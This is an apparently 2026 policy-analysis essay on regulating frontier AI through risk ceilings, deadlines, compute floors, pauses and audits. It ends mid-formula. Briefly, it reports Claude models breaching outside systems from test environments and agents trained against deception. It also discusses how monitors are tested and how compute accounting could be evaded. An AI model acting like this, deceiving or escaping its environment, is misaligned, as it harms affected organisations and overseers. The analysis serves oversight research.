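At full speed the hazard rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end. A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. A steady hazard of 1.20 would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

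Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Lifland and colleagues gave 1 percent as an average and expected the legal maximum to be higher because the early months are less dangerous. Without regulation, the hazard would exceed Gan's ceiling after about 13 months.

### Delay absorbs the uncertainty

A risk ceiling is a state-contingent commitment. The law fixes the highest permissible hazard, c, and the speed of development then depends on how well safety research has gone. Rearranging the hazard equation gives the fastest pace that stays within the ceiling:

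Ḟ = [c × e^S − h(F)] / k(F).

Suppose the ceiling is 0.05, the state hazard h is 0.2 and the step hazard k is 1. If S = 2, the laboratory may raise F by up to 0.17 a month. If S = 1, the existing model already exceeds the ceiling, even if the laboratory does not raise F at all.

Legislators can write this rule without knowing the safety productivity, but the delay depends heavily on it. Gan simulates a laboratory that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling and then moves the compute it saves into safety research. Gan chose the ceiling so that the delay would be 12 months at the central productivity. The delay is 33 months at half that productivity and 76 months at a quarter of it. These figures assume that the models are equally dangerous in each case. If weaker research instead goes with less dangerous models, so that the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent, the delays are 25 and 52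 months.

The second promise, the *development deadline*, is meant to rule out such delays. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months after its full-speed date. The deadline covers every level because a rival could overtake the laboratory at any of them. This fixed commitment removes the option of unlimited delay, which made the ceiling workable, so a regulator can now keep to the ceiling only if safety research is productive enough.

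### The shortest possible time

How unproductive is too unproductive follows from a short calculation. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Knowledge must reduce it by that factor before the period ends:

2.82 × e^(−S) ≤ 0.0492, so S ≥ ln 57.3 ≈ 4.05.

This amounts to 5.8 halvings. Knowledge grows fastest when all compute goes to safety research. At the central productivity, it then grows by 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month, so the laboratory needs at least 4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

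At productivity a, the minimum time is 17.2/a months. This fits into 30 months only if a is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57. Below that value, no rule can satisfy both promises. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the research cannot help, since the minimum time assumes the fastest possible learning throughout.

If a is 0.5, the minimum time is 34.4 months. A regulator who thinks a could be that low would have to either set a deadline that allows a delay of at least 16.4 months or raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month. Even that may not be enough, because the calculation assumes no compute goes to developing the models and ignores the step hazard.

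The result also depends on how far behind the rival is. Lifland and colleagues estimate the American lead at four to eight months, and reach a year only by assuming that a halt would slow China too. If the deadline allowed six months of delay, the minimum productivity would be 17.2/24, or 0.72.

A lower estimate of the danger reduces the safety productivity required only if the ceiling stays the same. Gan repeats the calculation for full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and finds the same minimum productivity of 0.57 each time, but tightens the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0102 a month in the 25 percent case. With the original ceiling of 0.0492 and a full-speed risk of 25 percent, knowledge would have to reduce the final hazard by a factor of 12 instead of 57, and a productivity of about 0.35 could be enough. Regulators who disagree about the size of the risk can agree on a ceiling, but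 they will still disagree about whether anyone can stay under it.

### Learn first, then replay

No policy can get below 0.57. To show what a policy can achieve, Gan constructs one called *learn-then-replay*. The laboratory stops improving its models for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. It then develops the models exactly as it would have at full speed, but 12 months later.

This holds back capability research less than it may seem to, because the stock of compute keeps growing. Suppose the laboratory starts with 100,000 chips and would have used 50,000 of them for capability research. A year later it has 400,000. It can run the same research programme on 50,000 chips, which are now 12.5 percent of the total, and the share stays at 12.5 percent as total compute and capability compute both grow. In Gan's strictest version, all the remaining compute goes to safety research.

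| Months | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 12–30 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| After 30 | 50% | 5% | 45% |

Using this policy requires knowing a slightly higher lower bound on productivity than the minimum calculation assumed. At full pace, the step hazard is as large as the state hazard, so the final hazard before any protection is 5.6 a month and S must reach 4.74, which includes one more halving than before. At a productivity of 0.69, the first year contributes 1.96 and the next 18 months contribute 2.78, just enough in total. Both promises hold whenever a is at least 0.69. Nobody knows whether another policy would work when a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

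Learn-then-replay is itself a fixed commitment, because the laboratory follows the same timetable whatever it learns about safety productivity. It meets the ceiling because the timetable is strict enough for the worst case the regulator has to consider. If safety research proves more productive than in that case, the risk falls while development continues at the same pace. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent at a productivity of 0.69 and 2 percent at the central value.

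In the scenario, full speed carries a 75 percent risk at the central value for safety productivity. Comparing that with the 8 percent understates the improvement, because full speed would also be more dangerous if research were less productive, with a risk of 93.5 percent at half the central value.

The weak point is Gan's assumption that the stock of compute doubles every six months under any rule. Under this policy the laboratory has no paying customers for two and a half years, and a company without revenue would struggle to keep buying chips. If its stock did not grow during the first year and then resumed its usual growth, capability research would again need half the compute, and the minimum productivity for the policy would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78. The promise could still be kept, but the company might not survive, and someone, presumably the government, would have to pay for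 the chips.

### Two ways to obey the same ceiling

The low risk of 2 percent comes more from the timetable than from the ceiling. Gan's other simulated laboratory, which slows down only when it has to, obeys the same ceiling and is also 12 months late at the central productivity, but its chance of catastrophe is 64.5 percent.

The results differ because of what each laboratory does before the cap starts to constrain it. The laboratory that waits runs at full speed for 13 months and accumulates a hazard of about 0.20. It then spends the remaining 17 months exactly at the cap, adding 17 × 0.0492, or about 0.83. The total hazard of 1.03 corresponds to a probability of roughly 64.5 percent. The laboratory that learns first stays far below the cap most of the time and reaches it only at the end, if at all.

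When safety research is unproductive, waiting until the cap binds can be worse than having no cap. At a quarter of the central productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 97.9 percent at full speed and 98.6 percent for a laboratory that waits, because that laboratory spends years near the cap.

A monthly ceiling therefore says little about the total. A laboratory at the limit for all 30 months would have a chance of catastrophe of

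1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30) = 77.2 percent,

slightly more than the 75 percent without any regulation. A government that wants to promise people a certain level of safety should limit the cumulative hazard instead. A total of 0.22, for instance, would hold the probability to about 20 percent. The laboratory that waits would have used up nearly all of this by month 13, so it would have a strong reason to start safety research early. Gan mentions such a budget and notes that it faces the same conflict with the deadline. It would also have to survive a long series of uncertain monthly assessments, in which a small but consistent error adds up.

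### What the promise costs, and what evidence is worth

In exchange for the guarantee, customers under the strictest version of learn-then-replay lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over five years, including everything from the first two years. The five-year percentage is much lower because compute and model quality grow so quickly that, at full speed, the services of all five years are worth almost 14 times those of the first two. If the full-speed period took 36 months instead of 18, customers would have to wait until month 48, and the five-year loss would be 43 percent.

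Gan does not adjust these values for the chance that a catastrophe ends the services. Doing so would reverse the comparison. At the central productivity, the policy delivers 87 percent of full-speed services and has a 98 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so its expected value is about 85 percent of full-speed services. Full speed has only a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over the period, so its expected value is less than a third. If the full-speed risk were much lower, the services customers lose under the policy would matter more.

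Better evidence about safety productivity makes the promise less demanding, because the laboratory has to prepare for the lowest productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. If that is 0.69, the laboratory needs the full year of learning and then all the compute it can spare. If the regulator can rule out everything below 1, seven and a half months of learning are enough, and the laboratory can then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers.

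| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it promise both the ceiling and the deadline? | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

The cheaper policy leaves a risk of 8 percent at the central productivity because it puts the gain from higher safety productivity into serving customers instead of reducing risk further. A regulator could split that gain differently.

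However, the evidence would have to be very precise. A month of ordinary safety research removes 4.8 percent of later hazard if productivity is 0.57, 5.8 percent if it is 0.69, and 8.3 percent if it is 1. A difference of one percentage point in this monthly effect therefore separates an impossible promise from a feasible one, and no existing measurement is nearly precise enough to detect that difference for an event that has never happened.

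### What is known about safety productivity

The available evidence concerns known faults in existing models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten such faults, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and built on those that worked. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

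The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and their best methods beat the best human proposals on all seven faults that people submitted proposals for. The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their proposals and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result still supports Amodei's view that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago.

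Nobody can yet convert such scores into hazard. The agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception. If the danger of losing control fell in the same proportion, S would rise by 1.9, almost half of the 4.05 needed to meet the ceiling. But S may hardly rise if the danger comes from the remaining deceptions or from faults that no test covers.

Figures on effort are even less informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September. If safety compute rose by as much, learning in Gan's model would be only about 17 percent faster. More importantly, the amount of work does not measure how much protection each month of it provides.

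### Learning early or late

The plan to learn first also assumes that what researchers discover about early models still protects people from much stronger ones. Gan tests what happens if half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of the period. Learn-then-replay then needs a productivity of 1.07, which is above the central value, while the proven minimum is only 0.49. This leaves a very wide range, from 0.49 to 1.07, in which nobody knows whether both promises are possible.

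Chen and colleagues offer some reassurance, but a model 4.7 times larger is a modest step compared with going from an automated programmer to a system that outperforms top experts in every field. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company relies on proxies because it cannot test a model in every situation, and newer models recognise artificial tests more easily. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. A safety method might still work on the next generation even if the old evidence for it no longer counts, but a regulator enforcing a ceiling needs evidence that it works.

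Lifland and colleagues would rather gain time late in the period, when the danger is greatest and more capable models can help with safety research. This is one of their arguments for a risk ceiling. In Gan's scenario an early month is worth more, because its discoveries protect everything that follows. Suppose the laboratory adds a month of ordinary safety research and then continues as before. The month reduces cumulative hazard by

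m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard while waiting. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. Later, less hazard remains to be prevented and the current model is itself more dangerous. From about month 16 on, an extra month does more harm than good.

Lifland and colleagues could still be right if research becomes more productive as models improve. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which safety research takes over the compute of capability research:

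| Assumption | Best month to start the pause |
|---|---|
| Constant productivity, no knowledge lost | 0 |
| Productivity triples, no knowledge lost | 0 |
| Constant productivity, half of knowledge lost | 2.1 |
| Productivity triples, half of knowledge lost | 9.2 |

Even in the last case, waiting until month 9 lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent. That is a small benefit for relying on a government to begin a pause nine months later, when stopping will mean giving up more and the pressure to continue will be stronger.

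A ceiling can still force the laboratory to wait. Under the same assumptions and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause fails because the research is too unproductive and too much of it becomes obsolete, and a later one fails because the laboratory has already broken the ceiling. At the original ceiling of 0.0492, no starting date works for this kind of pause.

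### Who keeps the promise

Gan assumes that the laboratory follows the rule and that the regulator can see the hazard, but neither assumption is safe. In practice, outside assessors would have to judge the hazard. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three laboratories compete for a commercial prize. Going faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning, but a catastrophe destroys the prospects of all three, and each counts only its own loss. They finish in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent.

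These figures come from the same illustrative scenario, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the race would match the scenario's full-speed pace. They show how tempted companies could be to break a ceiling even when all of them would be better off if everyone obeyed it. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry is much less protected than it would be under a rule that binds every company.

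If safety productivity is half the central value, the simulated laboratory that obeys the ceiling will be 33 months late, 21 months more than the deadline allows. Everyone will be able to see the delay, and perhaps a rival's better model, while the hazard remains a matter of expert opinion. The government is therefore more likely to relax the ceiling than the deadline, either openly or through more generous risk assessments. Lifland and colleagues accept this in part, since they would relax the limit if China accelerated and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. A law could specify in advance how far the ceiling may rise if China accelerates, and who must establish that it has. This would weaken the promise to the public, but companies could not argue for a higher ceiling merely because the existing one had become burdensome.

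## Fixed shares of compute chosen before the facts are known

Compute floors can be applied without assessing the hazard, so they avoid the argument about when to relax a ceiling. But they also fix the dates of development regardless of the risk, so if safety research turns out to be weak, the models will be more dangerous and arrive no later.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a similar pledge that OpenAI made in 2023, to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. This pledge covers a fixed amount of compute. If a company's compute quadruples in a year, as it does in Gan's scenario, that amount falls from a fifth of the total to a twentieth. A floor set as a share of current compute would grow with the total.

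### Dates that anyone can calculate

In Gan's model, the speed of development depends on how much compute goes to capability research and how capable the models doing that research are. Safety knowledge does not affect the speed, so with fixed shares, development follows the same timeline whatever safety research achieves.

To compare floors with a ceiling, Gan chooses floors that use exactly the 12 months of delay that the deadline allows. Capability research gets 7.7 percent of compute instead of 50, safety research gets 25 percent, and customers get the other 67.3 percent. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so the cut slows research by a factor M of √(50/7.7), or about 2.55. A level of capability that would arrive in month t₀ at full speed now arrives in month

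t = 12 × log₂[1 + M × (2^(t₀/12) − 1)].

For t₀ = 18 this gives 30 months. That is much less than the 46 months given by 2.55 × 18, because the slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later levels. The floors in the example by Lifland and colleagues leave 5 percent for capability research, which raises M to about 3.16 and the total to 33 months, three months past Gan's deadline.

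Eleven of the twelve months of delay under Gan's floors fall in the first half of the capability index, which contains only a quarter of the danger. The laboratory reaches the midpoint after 26.2 months, compared with 15.1 at full speed. It still covers the second half in 3.8 months, compared with 2.9 at full speed. Lifland and colleagues raise this objection to constant shares because they care most about slowing down late.

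Even so, at the central safety productivity, the floors reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 16 percent. If half of the knowledge becomes useless by the end of the period, they reduce it to about 28 percent.

### If safety research achieves nothing

When safety productivity is zero, the same floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 to 80.4 percent, because the slower laboratory accumulates more state hazard and learns nothing to offset it. The lag on models used for research raises the risk more, by 16.8 points. It slows research most when models have recently improved fastest. This happens near the end, when a month with the existing model is most dangerous.

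Safety productivity would have to be extremely low for the floors to backfire. At a quarter of the central value they still lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 points, while at a hundredth of it they raise the chance to 79.6 percent. (Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent in all these comparisons.)

A regulator who worries about this case can take the extra safety compute from customers alone. Capability research then keeps its 50 percent and every model arrives on its full-speed date, so if safety research turns out to be useless, customers lose some services and the danger does not increase. But if safety research works at the central productivity, this rule lowers the risk by only 29 points, about half as much as the floors do.

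### A pause while compute grows

A pause at the start lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything from it. During a 12-month pause the laboratory's compute quadruples, so it resumes capability research at twice its full-speed pace. This advantage shrinks to 35 percent as the laboratory catches up with its original schedule. It completes the advance in just over 11 months of research instead of 18, but because of the pause it finishes about five months late.

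Waiting at the start adds little risk, because the model in use then is the least dangerous one. Its hazard of 0.00235 a month adds 0.028 over the year. The laboratory then passes through the more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, which removes 0.201 of state hazard. Cumulative hazard therefore falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points to 70.3 percent. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, because the model in use by then is much more dangerous. A pause that begins in month 15 raises the chance of catastrophe by 7.7 points.

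Without any learning, the pause helps only because development is faster afterwards. People who want a pause may not like this, because faster development leaves outsiders less time to examine each model. Gan also assumes that the step hazard of an advance does not depend on how fast the laboratory makes it. If haste makes each step more dangerous, the chips that pile up during a pause, often called a *compute overhang*, add to the risk when development resumes.

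A rough calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the danger of each step rises in proportion to speed. Step hazard makes up half of the full-speed total of 1.386, and the laboratory is at least 35 percent faster throughout the catch-up, so the catch-up adds at least 0.24 to the total hazard. That is more than the 0.173 the pause saved, and the chance of catastrophe is then about 77 percent or more. A regulator could prevent the catch-up by imposing compute floors after the pause, but the saving of 0.173 depends on the catch-up.

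### Ten versions of the safety technology

Gan compares the rules in ten versions of the safety technology. The versions differ in how productive safety research is, whether it improves as models do, and how much early knowledge stays useful. They also differ in whether more chips speed up the research, whether the research advances capability as a side effect, and whether the danger continues after the period ends. Full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every version.

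| Rule | Change in risk, least favourable version (points) | Change in risk, most favourable version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −15 | −71 |
| Pause, with safety research continuing | −21 | −68 |
| Safety compute taken from customers only | −7 | −44 |
| Lag on models used for research | +12 | −36 |
| Risk ceiling | +24 | −74 |

The ceiling does better than the floors in only two of the ten versions, by at most 3 points, and it does worst when safety research is weak. Rules that delay development late in the period, such as the ceiling and the lag, do well when better models or more chips speed up safety research. They also do well when danger continues after the period, because knowledge gained at the end is then still useful.

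The table's comparison is somewhat unfair to ceilings in general. For ceilings, it uses the laboratory that waits until the ceiling binds rather than learn-then-replay, while the floors move compute into safety research from the first month.

The table also makes the ceiling look better than it should, because Gan resets each rule in each version to cause at most a year of delay, and doing this for a ceiling requires knowing the technology. If the regulator instead keeps the ceiling suited to the central productivity and the true productivity is half that, development is 25 months late instead of 12, and the chance of catastrophe is about 82 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If the models are instead as dangerous as in the central case, which makes the delay 33 months, the ceiling lowers the risk from 93.5 to 88 percent. The floors' dates do not change in either case.

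This is a good argument for floors if missing the deadline would be a disaster. But the floors do not limit the risk. If productivity is a quarter of its central value, the risk is still about 60 percent, and the law would contain nothing to stop development when that became clear.

### Choosing the shares by regret

The regulator still has to choose the shares, and the best ones might depend on facts it doesn't have. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that a decision-maker can discard any option if another is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. The best of the remaining options usually differs from state to state, and no criterion for choosing among them is uniquely correct.

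Gan uses *minimax regret*. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its result and the best result that any available option could have achieved in that state. The criterion selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a laboratory can spend a fixed sum either on safety research, which may or may not be productive, or on monitoring the models already in use, which helps a little in either case. The table gives the chance of catastrophe, with the regret in brackets.

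| Spending | Research is productive | Research is unproductive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly research | 10% (0) | 82% (4) | 4 |
| Even split | 20% (10) | 80% (2) | 10 |
| Mostly monitoring | 30% (20) | 78% (0) | 20 |

Minimax regret selects the first option. Maximin, which Tokson recommends, selects the last because that option has the lowest worst case, 78 percent. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two criteria, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases.

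Minimax regret also handles imperfect tests more sensibly than strict maximin. In the first worked example, strict maximin ranked a ban above a test that misses 1 percent of large harms. If the harm is large, the test's expected loss is 1 percent of 75, so its regret is at most 0.75. The ban has a regret of 15 if the harm is small, so the test is the minimax-regret choice.

### Thirteen technologies and one rule

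In Gan's exercise, the regulator must choose constant shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers before it knows which of 13 safety technologies is the real one. Whichever it is, the shares must meet the 12-month deadline and keep customers' losses within a limit. In the main case, customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would receive during the 18 months at full speed, or about two months' worth. Gan tries 11,804 divisions of compute, in steps of half a percentage point, and compares each with the division from the same list that would be best if the regulator knew the technology.

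The chosen shares depend on what happens to the chips that capability research no longer needs once development is complete:

| Share of compute customers can use afterwards | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Largest regret, ten technologies without spillover | Largest regret, all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the freed compute as well | 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 0.00 | 5.90 |
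| No more than before | 41% | 14% | 45% | 0.15 | 4.86 |

If customers can use the freed chips, a late finish hurts them a lot, so it is better to take the safety compute from them now than from capability research. If they can't, a delay hurts them little, and the compute should come from capability research. The choice also depends on the starting shares. Gan assumes that capability research begins with half of the compute, but if it begins with more than about 64 percent, it is the better source in both cases. Anthropic's stock market filing implies that at least 73 percent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

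In the ten technologies without *spillover*, meaning that safety research does not advance capability, the regulator does almost as well without knowing which technology it faces. Even when customers may lose up to six times as much, the rule it chooses comes within 0.28 points of what it would choose if it knew. One reason is built into the model. Without spillover, a given division of compute leads to the same dates and the same loss to customers in all ten technologies, so the regulator knows beforehand which divisions keep that loss within the limit. The other reason is a numerical finding for these ten cases: among the divisions within the limit, the one that leaves the least risk is nearly the same in each case, even though the amount of risk varies enormously.

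### When safety work also advances capability

In the other three technologies, a unit of compute spent on safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. Lifland and colleagues make the same assumption when they count their 25 percent for published safety research as another 5 percent for capability research. This spillover shortens the delay under their floors from 15 months to about 10, according to the formula for arrival dates.

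With spillover, better models reach customers sooner, which makes up for part of the compute that customers lose. A regulator who knew this would give safety research a larger share of compute, but one who doesn't know can't risk it, because customers would lose too much if there were no spillover. The regret is 5.4 points when spillover is the only change, and 5.9 when safety research also becomes faster as the stock of chips grows.

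This regret reflects a missed opportunity more than a failure of the rule. With 14.5 percent of compute in safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 58.7 percent with spillover and 58.1 percent without it, so the rule protects people almost equally well in both cases.

In the main case, finding out beforehand whether spillover exists would cut the regulator's largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all. Someone who wants to promise both a ceiling and a deadline has more reason to measure safety productivity than spillover, because the feasibility of that promise depends on safety productivity.

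Lifland and colleagues propose a way to learn how much safety research spills over into capabilities while the rule is in force. The government would first require companies to devote at least about 5 percent of their compute to safety research, a share low enough to be tolerable even if all of it effectively went to capabilities. It would then adjust what companies have to publish until the research improved safety without advancing capabilities much, and only then raise the minimum to 25 percent. This is a sensible way to begin, but it gives up some of the early safety research, which is the most valuable kind in Gan's model.

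### A regret of zero and a risk of 99 percent

In one of the 13 technologies, models remain as dangerous after the period ends as they were just before, until further safety research reduces the danger. The chosen rule has zero regret in this case, even though the chance of catastrophe is 99.25 percent, because no other division that Gan tried does better within the same limits. Those limits require the laboratory to complete the development within 30 months, so the comparison leaves out the option of not building the final model.

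Measuring the change in risk in percentage points also misses much of what the rule achieves in such a case. At full speed the risk would be 99.98 percent. The rule raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 0.02 to 0.75 percent and cuts the cumulative hazard from about 8.5 to 4.9. Gan notes that a criterion based on hazard instead of probability could rank the rules differently when the danger is this high.

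The exercise covers only rules that keep the same shares throughout. A timetable that is also fixed in advance can do better. With the central technology and the same cost to customers, constant shares leave a risk of 57.7 percent, while putting 25.8 percent of compute into safety research until capability reaches 0.3 on the index, and 5 percent after that, lowers the risk to 52.1 percent. A rule that responded to evidence might improve on this, but Gan does not test one. The estimate of the value of information also assumes that the regulator learns the truth about spillover for free and without error. Real evidence would be noisy, and the companies supplying it would benefit more from some findings than from others.

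All 13 technologies also share the same underlying hazard at each level of capability, so they leave out uncertainty about the size of the risk. This omission need not change which division of a given budget is safest. If the hazard is lower by the same proportion at every level, every division becomes safer and their order stays the same. Gan also varies how late the danger comes and how much of it is state hazard, and finds that neither changes the choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research.

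How large the budget should be depends on the size of the risk. If the full-speed risk is 75 percent, giving up 11.5 percent of services lowers it by about 17 percentage points. If the risk is 5 percent, the same sacrifice lowers it by less than 2 points. Two legislators with these different estimates could agree on how to divide the compute that customers give up and still disagree about whether customers should give up any.

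## What auditors can measure inside an AI company

A regulator using a compute floor doesn't have to estimate risk, but somebody still has to measure how a company uses its chips. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Under the accord, each company is due to hire an outside auditor by December 31.

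### The auditors' job under the accord

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers" the companies agreed to. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems. The control on hacking follows several accidents, including four cases Anthropic had reported in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In the other three layers, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are "operating as intended", and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports.

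The auditor therefore has the manageable task of judging the controls rather than the danger of the model. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitoring system screened more than a billion decisions by the company's research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That is some 21,000 blocked decisions, but the figure doesn't show how many bad ones got through. To estimate this, an auditor can plant forbidden actions and count how many the monitor stops. If it stops 190 out of 200, the estimated miss rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 9 percent. This estimate applies only to the kinds of action the auditor thought to plant.

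The words "as intended" are a weakness because the company decides what is intended. If one company plans to review 1 percent of its agents' transcripts and does so, while another plans to review all of them but reviews only 97 percent, the auditor would have a fault to report only at the second company.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and leaves the signatories to develop standards among themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, a month after they hire the people who will check them. None of the four layers contains a limit on capability or risk, or a penalty for failing an audit. Gan points out that the accord also sets no amount of compute for safety research. It is a fixed commitment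 without a trigger, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Outsiders cannot easily fill the gaps from the government's own rules, which are private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this secrecy.

### Counting chips

A contingent rule would require auditors to measure more than controls. Total compute is the easiest quantity to establish, because chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* converts the power capacity that OpenAI has disclosed for its data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are much less certain, because their parent companies own the chips and also use them for other purposes.

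The number of chips a developer owns can also be a misleading measure of the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some developers rent most of their compute. An auditor therefore needs the cloud provider's records as well as the developer's. Amazon and Microsoft are two of the largest providers. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

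Auditors can also compare a company's spending on compute with the chips it shows them. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the company showed an auditor chips that would cost only $7 billion a quarter to run or rent, the auditor would know to look for the rest.

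However, the total is little help in judging whether a company has obeyed a limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that during training. At this rate, 1.7 million H100s would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 41 hours, if they could all work on one training run. An inspector who knows only how many chips a company has cannot tell whether it used them during those 41 hours to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

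### What the compute is for

Cloud providers can often tell training from inference, according to research that Gan cites. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while inference consists of many small, separate jobs. Reinforcement learning blurs the difference because a model in training generates huge numbers of attempted answers, which is itself inference. A company may also train a new model on answers that an older one gave to customers.

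Telling safety research from capability research is harder still, since both can use the same chips, programs and staff. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, have the most detailed proposal. Both also worked on the AI Futures Project's four options. Under their scheme, a company records every job in a database, with the chips, the hours, the person or agent who started it, and the code and data or the model it used. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Anything that advances capabilities at all counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The company publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. In their illustration of a company that is not slowing down, the disclosure looks like this:

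| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that block misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability research, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If 10 percent of that compute went to capability work, the chance that the sample misses all of it is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If 2 percent did, the chance is about 55 percent. These figures assume that the auditor recognises any mislabelled project in the sample.

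Dean and Larsen think that determined companies could get around their basic method, for example by using compute outside the database or by misclassifying research. With additional measures, they expect to limit the error to about 6 percent. The rules it would serve are strict enough for an error of that size to matter. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, a company allowed to use 5 percent for capability research, as under the floors of Lifland and colleagues, could use 11 percent. By Gan's square-root rule, it would then advance almost 50 percent faster than the floors allow. By the same rule, a company that normally uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research could hide 6 percent during a complete pause and continue at about 35 percent of its usual pace.

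No company yet publishes such accounts. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it plans as a total rather than by workload. Anthropic has estimated that safety work received about 6 percent of its research compute, but the estimate is based on best-effort labels for a single week in July 2026.

A single week can be unrepresentative. If safety research uses 6 units of compute every week, its share is 6 percent when a big training run brings the total to 100 and 12 percent after the run, when the total is 50. The share also depends on how work is labeled. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that when work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. This makes the estimate of safety's share conservative, but a competitor that counted the same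 work as safety would look more responsible without doing anything differently.

A share of research compute can't be compared directly with the floors that Lifland and colleagues propose, which are shares of all compute. If research took all of the 73 percent of spending that did not go to paying customers in the first half of 2026, 6 percent of research spending would be 4.4 percent of the total, far below the 25 percent they would require.

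Without company records, outsiders have to use much weaker evidence. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a forum post, used a language model to sort the companies' publications by title into safety and other topics. This measures what companies choose to publish, which may have little to do with how they use their chips.

### Measuring capability

A limit on capability avoids the question of what each chip was doing, but it needs a reliable scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method that Ho and colleagues described in their paper on benchmarks. It assumes that the share of a test's questions a model answers correctly is

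1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

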